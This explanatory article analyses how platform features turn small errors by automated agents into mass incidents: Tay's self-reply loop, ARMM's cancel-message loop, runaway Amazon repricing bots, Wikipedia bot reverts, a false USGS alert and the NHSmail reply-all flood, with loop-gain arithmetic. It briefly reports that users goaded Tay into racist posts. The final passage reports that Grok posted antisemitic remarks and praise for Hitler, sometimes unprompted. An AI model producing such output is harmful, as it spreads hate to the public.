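# How online platforms turn small errors by automated agents into mass incidents

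## What turns a small software error into a mass incident?

An automated agent is a program that acts on a shared system without a person approving each action. Some agents use artificial intelligence, but many are a few dozen lines of ordinary code. The shared system, or platform, may be a social network, a mail system, a code host, a cloud service or a stock exchange. Agents make mistakes constantly, and most have little effect. Occasionally, though, a platform's ordinary features repeat a trivial mistake, or copy it to a very large audience, before anyone can stop it. A wrong date or a missing check can then affect thousands of people or move market prices.

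Many people watched a small incident unfold on Twitter on 30 March 2016. It did little lasting harm, but it had most of the features of the expensive incidents.

### The second launch of Tay

Microsoft built the chatbot Tay to talk like Americans aged 18 to 24. The company put it on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and took it down within about a day, after users had goaded it into a stream of racist posts in what was largely a deliberate attack. Tay's second failure was an accident that began shortly after midnight Pacific time on 30 March, when the account started posting again at high speed. Most of the posts consisted of one sentence: "You are too fast, please take a rest." ZDNet's *Microsoft's Tay AI chatbot wakes up, starts tweeting like crazy* cited a count by Russell Thomas, a security data scientist, of more than 4,200 posts in 15 minutes, or about 4.7 a second. Then the account went private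 and the posts stopped. Microsoft told reporters by email that it had "inadvertently activated" Tay during testing, according to The Star's *Microsoft's artificial intelligence 'chatbot' messes up again on Twitter* (2016).

Business Insider's *Microsoft's genocidal AI chatbot is broken again* offered an explicit guess about why Tay kept repeating that sentence: it was an automatic reply to anyone who wrote to Tay too often, and Tay had sent it to itself. International Business Times added that Tay put its own Twitter handle at the beginning of the messages, which would explain how it was replying to itself. If the guess is right, the loop ran as follows.

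1. A user, or several, sent Tay messages in quick succession. Tay's program registered too many messages and posted the stock reply.
2. The reply began with @TayandYou, Tay's own handle.
3. Twitter treated any post containing a handle as a "mention" and delivered it to the account with that handle. Tay's post therefore arrived among Tay's incoming messages.
4. Tay's program picked up the new message, registered that the sender was posting too fast, and sent that sender the stock reply. The sender was Tay, so the new reply also began with @TayandYou, and step 3 followed again.

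This loop could not end on its own. The stock reply was presumably meant to protect the bot from floods of messages, but each copy made Tay's own account look more like the source of a flood. A single check that made the program ignore messages from its own handle would have prevented the loop.

Reporters and users inferred all this from the posts they could see. Microsoft's statement covered the accidental activation but did not explain the loop. The first step is the least certain. The Register's *Microsoft's bigoted teen bot flirts with illegali-Tay in brief comeback* (2016) assumed that users were bombarding Tay with messages to derail it, but did not show that they were. Thomas, quoted in The Loop's *Microsoft’s troubled AI chatbot briefly hacked this morning, then shut down* (2016), argued instead that someone had hacked the account, because the posts looked nothing like Tay's earlier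 ones and all of them contained other users' handles. Microsoft's statement contradicts this theory. The handles also fit the self-reply explanation, because a program that copies every handle from an incoming message into its answer will copy its own too. That would explain how @TayandYou got into the replies, but it is also a guess.

The position of the handle also mattered because a post that begins with a handle normally has a small audience. According to Twitter's early 2015 help page *What are @replies and mentions?*, people saw someone else's reply in their home timeline only if they followed both the sender and the recipient. Fortune (2016) described the same rule as still in force that May. Tay's replies to a stranger therefore appeared only to people who followed both accounts, often nobody. But when Tay replied to itself, the sender and recipient were the same account, so the reply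 was shown to all of Tay's followers, whom International Business Times numbered at 214,000. This is a deduction from the wording of the rule, but it matches what people reported. Meyer (2016), in *Microsoft’s Tay ‘AI’ Bot Returns, Disastrously*, described a message that appeared several times a second and took over the feeds of more than 200,000 followers. Twitter, now X, still applies the rule, as X's *About different types of posts* confirms.

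### The parts of an incident

Tay, the agent in this case, read its messages and posted its replies through the *API* of the platform, Twitter. An API is the interface through which a program reads from a platform and acts on it. A program using an API doesn't have to wait for a person to read, think and type, so the only limits on its pace are the speed of the machines and any caps somebody has set.

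The *trigger* is the small initial error. Here it had two parts: a test switched on a live account, and the reply code did not check who the sender was. Either alone would probably have gone unnoticed.

*Fan-out* is the number of people or programs that one action reaches automatically. Tay's fan-out could change from a few to 214,000 without anyone choosing the larger number, because it depended on which handle came first in the post.

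A *feedback loop* is a chain in which an agent's output returns as its own input, directly or through others. Tay's loop was the shortest kind, involving one agent and one platform. Longer loops run through several agents and are harder to see, because each agent may be behaving as its designer intended.

Many agents can also go wrong together without replying to each other, if they all read and act on the same source, or *shared input*, at the same time. A news feed can be a shared input, and a stock's price is one for every trading program that watches it. Tay's loop did not need a shared input, but its posts could easily have become one. If a few hundred of its followers had been bots that answer whatever appears in their feed, each post would have triggered replies from all of them at once.

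A *brake* is anything that slows or stops an agent. It may be automatic, like a rate limit (a cap on actions in a given time) or a circuit breaker (a rule that suspends activity when a measured quantity crosses a threshold). It may also be a person who locks the account. Tay's account went private after about 15 minutes, which suggests that a person intervened. Gizmodo Australia (2016) could not tell at the time whether Microsoft or Twitter had done it.

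### Loop gain

Whether a loop fizzles or runs away depends mostly on one number. Call it the *loop gain*, *g*: the average number of new actions that one action causes. Start with a single action. It causes *g* actions in the first round, those cause *g*² in the second, and so on, so the total is

1 + *g* + *g*² + *g*³ + …

When *g* is below 1, the terms shrink and the sum comes to 1/(1 − *g*). A gain of 0.5 turns one action into 2 in total, a gain of 0.9 turns it into 10, and a gain of 0.99 turns it into 100, so the small increase from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the consequences ten times larger. When *g* is above 1, the terms grow and the sum has no limit.

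| Loop gain | Average actions in round 10 | Average actions in round 50 | Average total from one trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | practically 0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.005 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 100 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | no limit |
| 1.1 | 2.6 | 117 | no limit |

At a gain of 1.1, the fiftieth round is about 117 times the size of the trigger, and the rounds up to that point total nearly 1,300 actions. The hundredth round would be almost 14,000 times the size of the trigger. Real loops eventually stop growing because they run out of something, such as server capacity, money or agents that have yet to respond, but they can do damage long before then.

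Researchers on financial markets use the same sum. *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets* (2012) shows that when the gain is below 1 and outside triggers arrive at a steady rate, the share of all events that were triggered by other events equals the gain. In a system with a gain of 0.9, nine actions in ten are responses to earlier actions inside the system, and one in ten has an outside cause. Such a system can look busy and healthy even though its gain is quite close to 1, the threshold for a runaway cascade.

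Because *g* is an average, chance also affects whether a chain runs away. Each of Tay's self-replies caused exactly one more, so the gain was exactly 1 and the chain would never have ended by itself. If the number of new actions per action varies at random, with an average of 1, the chain eventually dies out (*Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model*, 2013), though it may grow very large first. Even when the average is above 1, a runaway is not certain. Suppose the number of new actions per action follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for independent random events, with an average of 1.1. A chain that starts from one action then dies out about 82% of the time, but ten separate triggers have a roughly 86% chance of producing at least one runaway. A faulty rule can therefore fire several times without causing a runaway, and the people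 who run it may reasonably but wrongly conclude that it is safe.

Even a gain of exactly 1 was enough in Tay's case, because each pass took so little time. The observed 4.7 posts a second could have come from one chain with a round trip of about a fifth of a second, or from several slower chains running at once. Any user whose messages set off another self-reply would have started another endless chain, so the total volume could rise even though no single chain was growing.

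### From actions to deliveries

Loop gain counts what the agent does. To get from there to what people receive, multiply by the fan-out.

High Scalability's *The Architecture Twitter Uses to Deal with 150M Active Users* explains how this multiplication worked inside Twitter around 2013, drawing on a talk by Raffi Krikorian, then the company's vice-president of engineering. When a post came in through the API, Twitter's software looked up the sender's followers and began inserting the post's ID into each follower's stored timeline. A post from an account with 20,000 followers could cause 20,000 insertions, and Twitter aimed to finish delivery within five seconds. The post's text, Krikorian explained, was almost irrelevant to this process, so the software would deliver the four-thousandth copy of a sentence the same way it delivered the first.

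If Tay posted three times a second, a cautious round figure, to 200,000 followers, its posts produced 600,000 deliveries a second, or 36 million a minute. In his talk three years earlier, Krikorian put deliveries across all of Twitter at about 21 million a minute. Thomas's count and the figure of 214,000 followers give about 900 million deliveries over the 15 minutes.

These numbers are upper limits, because Twitter skipped the stored timelines of people who had not logged in for 30 days, and not every delivered post was read. But each stored timeline held at most 800 entries, according to High Scalability. If that limit still applied in 2016, Tay's posts would have filled an active follower's stored timeline in just under three minutes, pushing out everyone else's posts.

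Fan-out can also raise the gain. If one action reaches *F* recipients, and a fraction *p* of them respond automatically with an action of similar reach, then *g* = *p* × *F*. With a fan-out of 200,000, the gain reaches 1 when one recipient in 200,000 responds this way. A platform that gives its users large audiences can therefore safely have very few automatic responders with large audiences of their own.

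### What decides the size of the harm

The same loop can be a nuisance on one platform and ruinous on another, depending largely on how quickly it runs compared with how quickly people react. To stop Tay, somebody had to notice its posts, recognize them as a fault, find a person with the authority to act, and lock the account. If this had taken one minute, Tay would have sent about 280 posts instead of 4,200. With a gain of 1, the harm from a delay is proportional to its length. With a gain of 1.1, the volume doubles roughly every seven rounds. At a fifth of a second per round, it doubles about every second and a half, which is too fast for anyone to intervene in time.

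The damage also depends on whether the actions can be undone. Posts are fairly easy to undo. ZDNet watched the account's total fall from 100,000 to 98,900 as the posts disappeared, with the count still dropping. Deleting posts clears the feed, though it doesn't undo the disruption they have already caused. Completed share purchases are harder to undo because the buyer can get rid of the shares only by selling them at whatever price the market offers. This is how a faulty program could cost the trading firm Knight Capital about $460 million in 45 minutes in 2012.

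It also matters whether the rate limit is inside the agent or outside it. Tay apparently had one inside, the stock reply that told fast senders to rest, but it relied on the agent's faulty identification of who was writing to it. An outside limit doesn't have that weakness. If Twitter had enforced a cap of one post every ten seconds, the loop would have continued, but it would have produced only 90 posts in the quarter of an hour and done almost no harm, even if nobody at Twitter had understood why Tay was posting.

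Without such a limit, ordinary users had to stop the flood of posts themselves. Unfollowing Tay did not always work. ZDNet reported that some former followers kept receiving its posts until they blocked the account. The likely reason is how Twitter handles mentions. Unfollowing an account removes its posts from the home timeline, but a post that contains someone's handle still goes to that person's notifications. According to Thomas, every one of Tay's posts contained other people's handles.

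## How do bots get caught in loops with themselves and with each other?

Tay apparently got stuck answering its own posts. Two bots can get stuck in much the same way if each replies automatically to whatever the other sends, and bots with conflicting instructions can keep undoing each other's work for years. The harm depends largely on what the bots repeat and whether it grows with each repetition.

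### A bot that answers itself

Twenty-three years before Tay, a program named ARMM made a similar mistake on Usenet, a worldwide system of discussion boards called newsgroups. Usenet has no central operator. Its servers pass one another articles and control messages, which are instructions to the servers. A cancel message is a request for every server to delete an earlier article. Richard Depew of Munroe Falls, Ohio, wrote ARMM (Automated Retroactive Minimal Moderation) to send cancel messages automatically for articles from sites that let people post anonymously.

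Depew had argued openly for the idea, which was controversial. Templeton's *Origin of the term "spam" to mean net abuse* describes it as retro-moderation, in which a moderator would remove articles after they appeared instead of approving them in advance. In a 1993 message, *Re: warning to "sci" anonymous posters*, Depew said he had emailed each recent anonymous poster in the science newsgroups to explain what might happen that weekend.

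But ARMM had a bug. According to the Jargon File's entry *ARMM*, in a dictionary of programmers' slang, the program's detector for anonymous articles also reacted to ARMM's own control messages. ARMM posted a control message, mistook it for another anonymous article and posted a new control message. Each message caused exactly one more, so the loop gain was 1, as it was for Tay. *Cancel Messages* (Skirvin, 1999) attributes the bug to "a simple spelling error". A misspelling in a check meant to exempt ARMM's own messages would fit both explanations, but neither source shows the code.

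The loop posted about 200 messages to news.admin.policy, the newsgroup for discussing how Usenet was run. By Skirvin's account, it ran for several hours, or very roughly one message a minute. Tay, by comparison, posted almost five a second. ARMM's messages did damage even at this slow rate because each was longer than the one before.

Every Usenet article starts with headers, labelled lines that give its subject, ID and so on. ARMM built each new message's headers by copying those of the message it was responding to and adding text, so the headers grew longer with every message. According to the Jargon File, each header eventually took up several screens.

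Suppose each pass added *k* characters to a header. The header of message *n* was then *kn* characters longer than the original, and the extra text in the first *N* messages came to

*k* × (1 + 2 + … + *N*) = *k* × *N*(*N* + 1)/2.

If each pass added 30 characters, the header would reach 6,000 characters by message 200, or about three screens of text at the time. The extra text in all 200 messages would total roughly 600,000 characters. If the loop had run ten times as long, there would have been a hundred times as much extra text, because the total grows with the square of the number of messages. So the load on the servers accelerated even though each message triggered only one more (a loop gain of 1).

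The messages crashed at least one mail system. The Jargon File doesn't explain how, but many programs of the time reserved a fixed amount of memory for a header line and could fail when a longer one arrived. Usenet's servers also send one copy of each article to every interested host, a method called "a flooding algorithm" in a draft standard from the IETF, the body that writes the internet's technical standards. Servers reject an article if they already have one with the same ID, but this check didn't stop ARMM's messages because each had a new and longer ID. Some people paid line charges for their Usenet feed, so they had to pay to receive these messages.

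The Jargon File dates the incident to the night of 30 March 1993, but a post by Joel Furr, quoted by Digital Trends, gives 31 March. The Jargon File's entry repeats much of Furr's wording, so the two accounts are probably not independent. Templeton credits Furr with being the first to call a Usenet posting "spam", and Depew used the word when apologizing.

A cancelbot could do more harm than ARMM without any loop. Skirvin thought the worst case, far worse than ARMM, was a misconfigured program that cancelled everything posted from netcom.com. Each of its mistakes removed something a person had written, while ARMM's loop mostly produced clutter.

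### Two bots that answer each other

Two mailboxes that reply automatically can get caught in a loop. Suppose Anna writes to a company's help desk and then switches on an out-of-office reply. The help desk's software confirms that it has received her message. Anna's mailbox replies that she is away, the help desk confirms receipt of that, and so on. A person would soon stop replying, but a simple auto-responder treats every message as if it were the first. If each message takes ten seconds, the two mailboxes will exchange 8,640 messages a day.

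The gain here is 1, because each message goes to one mailbox and produces one reply. A mailing list can raise it. Suppose three subscribers have automatic replies that go to the whole list, and each responder ignores its own posts. A single post by a person draws three replies. Each reply then triggers the other two responders, so the number of messages doubles every round and reaches 1,536 in the tenth. If the list has 1,000 subscribers, that round alone produces about 1.5 million deliveries.

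Something like this happened in March 2002, when a women's magazine based in Singapore forwarded its mail to a large set of addresses, most of them mailing lists, according to Slashdot's *Looping E-mails Beat The Net Down*. The set also included help and subscription addresses of the type that confirm receipt automatically. If those confirmations went back to the magazine, its forwarding rule would have sent each one to the entire set again. Each confirmation would then have produced roughly as many new ones as there were addresses that replied, a gain that could be far above 1. Slashdot gives no count of the messages, and its headline is probably an exaggeration.

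Mail can also return to a list without an auto-responder. *Re: NANOG botch* (Hensley, 1999) describes a flood on the mailing list of the North American Network Operators Group, whose subscribers run large parts of the internet. Mail for one subscriber at Raytheon had backed up for about a week on a company machine. When the destination machine came back up, the backlog began returning to the list, which sent it to everyone. The list's managers removed the subscriber and installed a filter, but many messages already in the queue still went out. They then had the list software mark its messages so that it could recognize any that came back.

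### The $23.7 million book about flies

In the spring of 2011, two booksellers on Amazon got into a loop in which the number of actions stayed constant but the price of a book kept growing. Michael Eisen, a biologist whose laboratory wanted another copy of Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly*, found 15 used copies starting at $35.54 and two new ones, the cheaper of which was listed at $1,730,045.91. He watched the page for about a week and worked out the two sellers' pricing rules, as he describes in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011).

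Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price to 0.9983 times that of its competitor, bordeebook. Several hours later, bordeebook set its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. One full round therefore multiplied the price by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268.

That is the loop gain, with the price as the quantity going round. Each seller still changed its price only once per round.

Neither seller confirmed these rules, but the prices leave little doubt. If you start from $1,730,045.91 and apply bordeebook's factor three times, with profnath's in between, you get $3,536,674, and Eisen recorded $3,536,675.57. The price peaked on 18 April at $23,698,655.93, which is ten rounds of repricing above bordeebook's price when Eisen first looked.

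After *n* rounds, a starting price of $100 becomes $100 × 1.268ⁿ. To reach $23 million it has to grow by a factor of 230,000, so the number of rounds is

*n* = ln(230,000) / ln(1.268) ≈ 52.

At one round a day, a price of $100 in late February would have reached the mid-April peak. The table compares this with a case in which profnath undercuts bordeebook by 25%, which lowers the gain to 0.953.

| Rounds | Price with a gain of 1.268 | Price with a gain of 0.953 |
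|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | $100 |
| 10 | $1,078 | $62 |
| 20 | $11,600 | $38 |
| 30 | $125,000 | $24 |
| 40 | $1.35 million | $15 |
| 52 | $23.4 million | $8 |

To cancel out bordeebook's markup, profnath would have had to undercut bordeebook's price by about 21.3%. With a smaller undercut, the price keeps rising forever. A larger one brings the gain below 1, which would have prevented the absurdly high price but made the price fall towards zero instead.

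The sellers needed to tie the price to something outside the loop, such as what one of them had paid for the book. If each round multiplies the price by 0.953 and one seller also adds a fixed $5, the price settles at 5/(1 − 0.953), or about $106, wherever it starts. If each round multiplies the price by 1.268, adding a fixed amount only makes it climb faster, and the sellers would need to set a maximum. Eisen noted that neither program seemed to have any "sanity check" on its output.

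Each rule made some sense by itself. Profnath presumably had a copy and wanted to be the cheapest seller by a small margin. Bordeebook's rule is odder, since buyers could see that its copy cost more. Eisen's preferred explanation, though a guess, was that bordeebook didn't have the book. It had a much longer record of customer ratings and could hope that someone would pay extra for a trusted seller. It would then buy profnath's copy and send it on, which required a price comfortably above profnath's.

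On 19 April profnath's price fell to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon followed to $134.97, again 1.27059 times as much. Someone had evidently noticed the price, but at least one of the rules was still running. Anderson (2011), in *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon*, found the book at $237.19 on 23 April. The old factors would have taken bordeebook's price from $217 straight to $275, so someone may have changed something, but the price was climbing again.

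The loop did little harm, partly because it was slow. As Techdirt's *The Infinite Loop Of Algorithmic Pricing On Amazon* pointed out, the sellers' programs seemed to check prices only once a day. If they had checked every minute, the same 52 rounds would have taken less than an hour.

### Bots that undo each other's work

Wikipedia's bots fix links, remove vandalism and do other routine upkeep. In 2014 they made about 15% of all edits. Sometimes one bot undoes another's edit by restoring an earlier version of the page, which Wikipedians call a revert. If the other bot then restores its own version, the two can keep reverting each other indefinitely. The loop doesn't grow, because the page only alternates between two versions.

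Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2017) measured how common this was in *Even good bots fight*. They identified 1,549 bots in the editing histories of 13 language editions of Wikipedia from 2001 to about 2010. To find reverts, they computed a short fingerprint of an article's full text after every edit. When a fingerprint matched an earlier one, someone had restored an old version, and the researchers recorded a revert against whoever had made the first edit after that version.

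Over the ten years, bots on English Wikipedia reverted other bots 105 times each on average, while human editors reverted other humans 3 times each. The average for bots reverting other bots was 185 on Portuguese Wikipedia and 24 on German Wikipedia. But bots edit far more than people do, and a smaller share of their edits were reverts. The difference between the Portuguese and German editions disappeared once the researchers accounted for how much the bots edited.

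Tsvetkova and colleagues kept a running score for each pair of bots, which went up by one when the first bot reverted the second and down by one when the second reverted the first. Pairs of humans tended to have lopsided scores, with one person doing most of the reverting. Bots reverted each other more evenly, typically about a month apart, and could continue for years. The researchers concluded that well-meaning bots "may end up in continuous disagreement". They also reported that most of the disagreement involved bots that maintained links between language editions, and that it had probably ended in 2013, when a central database called Wikidata took over those links.

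Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, disputed that these reverts were fights. Both had contributed to Wikipedia for over ten years, and Halfaker worked for the foundation that runs the site. These ties gave them a stake in Wikipedia's reputation, but also the knowledge to tell what the bots were doing. They built a new dataset covering seven language editions up to the end of 2016, published their code, and investigated individual cases.

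One of these involved Xqbot and DarknessBot, a pair that journalists covering the earlier study had been given as an example of conflict. In February 2009 a person renamed the article on relations between Japan and the United States, adding spaces around the dash. An older title now redirected readers to a page that redirected them again, so Xqbot pointed the older title directly at the new one. Seven months later another person removed the spaces, and DarknessBot updated the link in the same way, which restored the text from before Xqbot's edit. Because the fingerprints of the two versions matched, this counted as one bot reverting another, even though both were running the same code for the same purpose and any disagreement was between the people renaming the article.

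Geiger and Halfaker found 561,936 reverts of one bot by another in articles. In 93.9% of them, the reverted bot never reverted the other bot on that page. The median revert came 62 days after the edit it undid. Geiger and Halfaker sorted the reverts by purpose, using the summaries that bots leave with their edits, and checked random samples by hand. About 96% of the reverts were upkeep of links and redirects. They estimated that no more than 4% were genuine conflict, and probably about 0.5%, or some 3,000 reverts.

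Their data cover six years that the first study did not, and the removal of many links in 2013 increased the total, so the share of conflict before 2011 could have been somewhat higher. But the link bots that dominate their data are the same type that Tsvetkova and colleagues found to be behind most of the disagreement.

Some of the loops were real, though. In July 2016 a bug made Cyberbot II delete parts of references when it was supposed to add links to archived copies. AnomieBOT, which repairs broken references, put the missing parts back, and Cyberbot II deleted them again. This produced 41 reverts in four days on the article about the foreign relations of the Central African Republic. There were 396 reverts across 15 pages. Cyberbot II's developer disabled it after several people complained, and then fixed the bug.

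Mathbot and FrescoBot had a much slower loop. Mathbot maintained lists of mathematical topics and wrote each link with a label that repeated the page's title. FrescoBot removed these labels every month or two, and Mathbot restored them at its next daily update. This went on unnoticed from April 2010 to October 2012. Neither bot was malfunctioning, and their developers had no real disagreement. One of the developers fixed the problem when he heard about it.

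### What a log can show about loops

Much of the dispute stems from how the two teams counted reverts. In a feedback loop, one bot's edit has to cause the other's. Tsvetkova and colleagues, however, added up the reverts between two bots across all articles. If one bot corrects the other on a page about Estonia and the other corrects the first on a page about Niels Bohr, the pair's score goes up and then down, and the bots appear to be fighting. Geiger and Halfaker counted each page separately and found that the bots had rarely returned to the same page to restore their own versions.

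Even when two bots repeatedly revert each other on a single page, both may be working as intended. When an administrator locks a page, one bot adds a notice, and another removes it after the lock expires. If the page is locked often, the bots revert each other many times. Both are responding to the administrator, and neither would act if the administrator stopped locking the page. Geiger and Halfaker counted 54,946 reverts between bots on a page where a queue was working normally, with some bots filing reports of vandalism and others clearing the completed ones.

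An edit that another bot undoes within minutes is more likely to be part of a conflict than one undone after three years. But a strict time cutoff could miss a slow loop such as Mathbot's. The bots' edit summaries can also be misleading, because they record what a developer expected the program to do. Cyberbot II continued to label its edits as rescuing references while it was deleting them.

A count of reverts also misses any loop that doesn't restore an earlier state exactly. ARMM's messages were all different, and the price of *The Making of a Fly* kept reaching new highs, so the fingerprint method would have missed both loops. The most reliable check is to stop one agent and see whether the other stops too, but researchers working from old logs can't do that.

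Even after the replication, *Computational Sociology of Humans and Machines; Conflict and Collaboration* (2024) again reports that pairs of Wikipedia bots reverted each other for years without human editors detecting it. It estimates that other bots revert about 2% of bot edits in some language editions. The case of Mathbot and FrescoBot shows that a loop can last for years. However, the 2% figure counts reverts, and most of the reverts that Geiger and Halfaker examined were not part of any loop.

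## How do mentions, reposts and notifications carry one mistake to many people?

A single mistaken message can cause a mass incident without a loop if the platform copies it to a large audience, even if the sender expected only twenty readers. How many people it reaches depends on who chooses the recipients. Whether each recipient gets a separate copy or a reference to the original affects how easily the sender can withdraw it.

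### Who chooses the recipients

| Feature | Who decides that a message is delivered | What happens if the sender deletes the original |
|---|---|---|
| Follower feed | Each follower, in advance | The post disappears from the feeds |
| Repost | Anyone who sees the post, on behalf of their own followers | Reposts disappear, but screenshots remain |
| Mention of a person | The sender | The post disappears, but emails about it remain |
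| Mention of a team | The sender, though someone else decides who is in the team | The same |
| Mailing list | The sender, though the list's software looks up the members | Nothing, because every member has a copy |
| Push alert | The publisher, for people who signed up | The alert usually remains, and the publisher can only send a correction |
| Recommendation | The platform's ranking software | The platform stops showing the post |

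Follower feeds and reposts mostly point to the original post instead of copying it. Twitter's stored timelines held only post IDs, so a deleted post left nothing to display. A repost also disappears when the original is deleted. If someone posts a screenshot, however, it is part of a new post, which the original author can't delete.

A mailing list is one email address that stands for many people. When a message arrives there, the list's software sends a copy to each member's mailbox, where the sender has no control over it. Some office mail systems let senders recall a message, but this generally works only inside one organization.

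A mention creates a notification on the platform, which may also trigger an email or a phone alert. On GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code, a mention can name a whole team. According to GitHub's *Introducing Team Mentions*, this subscribes every member to the discussion. One mention can therefore increase the number of people who receive each later comment, since members keep receiving them until they unsubscribe.

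A recommendation system shows a post to some users, measures their response, and shows it to more people if the response is strong. Suppose it treats replies as a sign of interest and shows a post to 150 more people for every reply. If one viewer in 100 replies, each group of viewers is 1.5 times as large as the last, and the groups keep growing until the reply rate falls to one in 150. This happens even if every reply is a complaint, so people who reply to correct a bot's mistake also spread it. Real ranking systems combine many signals, so this example is simplified.

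### An earthquake from 1925

On 21 June 2017 the US Geological Survey (USGS), the government agency that monitors earthquakes, emailed its subscribers about a magnitude 6.8 earthquake near Santa Barbara, California, that had happened in 1925. Researchers at the California Institute of Technology had been updating the earthquake's recorded location. According to USGS's *Errata for Latest Earthquakes*, the notification software misread the date, changed the year to 2025 and sent the alert at 4:49 p.m. Pacific time.

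One recipient of the alert was Quakebot, a program at the *Los Angeles Times* that inserts figures from USGS alerts into a prewritten article. The newspaper published the result as current news and tweeted it. A spokesperson told iMediaEthics (2017) that an editor reviews every Quakebot article before publication, but the newspaper described the tweet, which it later deleted, as "automated". The editor may have missed the date, or the tweet may not have needed an editor's approval.

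A program could have caught the error by comparing the date in the alert with the current date. According to *California earthquake alarm sounded* (2017), newsrooms across the United States received the same email, but few acted on it because it was dated 29 June 2025. The harm could have been greater if the recipients that failed to check the date had been trading programs that buy and sell on the news.

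The corrections arrived at different speeds, and people who relied on email waited longest. USGS announced the false alarm on Twitter shortly afterwards and put a fuller statement on its website within half an hour, but emailed a correction only about an hour after the alert, according to Anchorage Daily News' *A massive earthquake was reported in California on Wednesday by mistake* (2017). The *Times* added a correction to its article at 4:55 p.m., according to its own log, although it took 20 minutes to retract the story according to Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Twitter, newsrooms quiver over false alarm about massive Calif. quake* (2017).

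Almost all of the trouble came from sending the error out as a notification. The USGS website showed the 1925 earthquake correctly throughout, and only the notification system got the year wrong. If a private chatbot had made the same mistake, it would have misinformed just the few people who asked about earthquakes near Santa Barbara that afternoon.

USGS has also had trouble delivering corrections. In May 2015 seismic waves from large earthquakes off Alaska and Japan caused its automatic systems to report several earthquakes in California that hadn't happened. A seismologist quickly deleted the false reports, but a software fault kept the "delete" emails from reaching subscribers. In August 2011 an analyst accidentally deleted the entry for a real magnitude 3.5 earthquake, and the system emailed a deletion notice to everyone who had received the original alert. Staff restored the entry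 on the website about 40 minutes later, but the software emailed updates only when a magnitude changed significantly, so subscribers never received a message saying that the earthquake was real.

After the 2017 alert, Bob DeGroot of USGS told iMediaEthics that a person would now have to confirm automatic alerts. This can't apply to all of them, because USGS says it still publishes most US earthquakes automatically. It sent out another false alert in November 2020. USGS has found that stricter checks also hold back reports of real earthquakes.

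### A test email to 840,000 accounts

On 14 November 2016, an IT contractor in Croydon sent a test message to a distribution list on NHSmail, the email system of England's National Health Service. She thought the list had fewer than 20 members, but because of a configuration error it included every NHSmail account in England, about 840,000. Digital Health News' *500m emails flood NHS during #replyallgate* (2017) reports that an internal review by NHS Digital, which ran the system, counted 500 million emails in 75 minutes, compared with three to five million on a normal day.

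The test message accounted for less than 0.2% of these messages. By itself, it would have increased the day's traffic by about a fifth. Most of the rest came from recipients who pressed "reply all", often to ask why they had received the message or to be taken off the list. They couldn't see the error, and each would have thought they were replying to a small group.

About 600 people, or one recipient in 1,400, could have generated the 500 million messages by each replying once to the whole list of 840,000. Staff quoted in Digital Health News' *Whoops, I sent an email to 840,000 NHS accounts* (2016) had received up to 300 replies, about half that estimate, but many messages may still have been waiting in queues.

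Automatic replies probably played a small part compared with the replies people wrote themselves. In a status alert quoted in Pulse's *GPs suffer email issues after NHS worker accidentally messages everyone*, NHS Digital blamed "recipients replying" and did not mention out-of-office messages. These normally go only to the person who wrote, and only once. If 5% of the accounts had one switched on and nothing suppressed them, each of 600 people writing to the list would have received 42,000 automatic replies. That would come to 25 million messages, or 5% of the total.

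NHS Digital disabled "reply all" and deleted the list, which prevented new replies but did not remove the copies already in mailboxes and queues. Some delays continued the next day because staff were deleting the unwanted emails, according to Digital Health News' *Severe NHSmail delays should have eased*. NHS Digital couldn't rely on email to explain the problem, so it had to dictate its statement by telephone or send it by text message, Silicon UK reported.

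The message was harmless, so delivery caused all of the harm. Accenture supplied the system, and its contract with NHS Digital required a limit on how many emails a user could send at once, but Accenture had not yet built that limit. If the contractor had typed her test into a private chatbot, she would have received one answer and nobody else would have known.

### Mentioning a team of 400,000

Epic Games makes Unreal Engine, a program for building video games, and shares its code on GitHub. Anyone who wants to see the code has to join Epic's group there, so the group's main team had nearly 400,000 developers. SegmentFault reports that a beginner proposed a trivial change to a text file and mentioned the whole team, hoping for quicker approval. GitHub notified the developers and subscribed them to the discussion, so they also received the replies. The reported total of more than 60 million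 emails is much less certain. It would require about 150 messages per person, which is possible if enough people replied to complain.

*Someone at EpicGames accidentally sent over 375000 emails* is a first-hand account of a similar mishap, when the group had about 125,000 members. A user on Epic's own forum noticed that GitHub was subscribing everyone in the group to each new repository, or project folder, including copies that members made for themselves. Three members made copies within three hours, and the user multiplied three by 125,000 to get the number of emails. The likely cause was a changed setting. None of the three had mentioned anyone, and copying a repository is a routine action that normally notifies hardly anybody.

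Both mistakes were small. The beginner's proposal deserved perhaps a minute of one person's time, and almost all the annoyance came from notifying so many people about it. On GitHub, putting an @ sign before a team's name notifies its members. A private chatbot could have written the same thing in an answer without bothering anyone, because the @ sign is only punctuation there.

Removing the original post doesn't help much once notifications have gone out. Scammers have mentioned large numbers of GitHub users so that GitHub would email them a fraudulent offer from its own address. According to Digital Seams' *A recent phishing attack on GitHub*, GitHub removed the scammers' repository a few hours after users reported it, but the emails had already been sent. The emails didn't show the long list of mentioned names, so a recipient could easily mistake the offer for a personal message.

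GitHub has also sent a message to the wrong people itself. In 2013 one of its programs emailed customers whose licences were about to expire, putting the addresses of everyone in the customer's organization in the "To" field. It found those addresses with a database search that included a condition limiting the results to one organization. After a security update to Rails, the software framework the program used, another condition could replace that one instead of adding to it. GitHub's *Today's Email Incident* (2013) explains that the email then went to many customers and showed them one another's addresses. Deleting the email could not undo that disclosure. As with the NHS test message, the mistake was in the list of recipients rather than the text, and GitHub said it would add sanity checks on recipients.

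### Grok and the threads it was tagged in

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owns X. When someone mentions @grok in a discussion on X, the chatbot's account posts a public reply there. On 8 July 2025 the account posted antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler, sometimes without users prompting it to do so.

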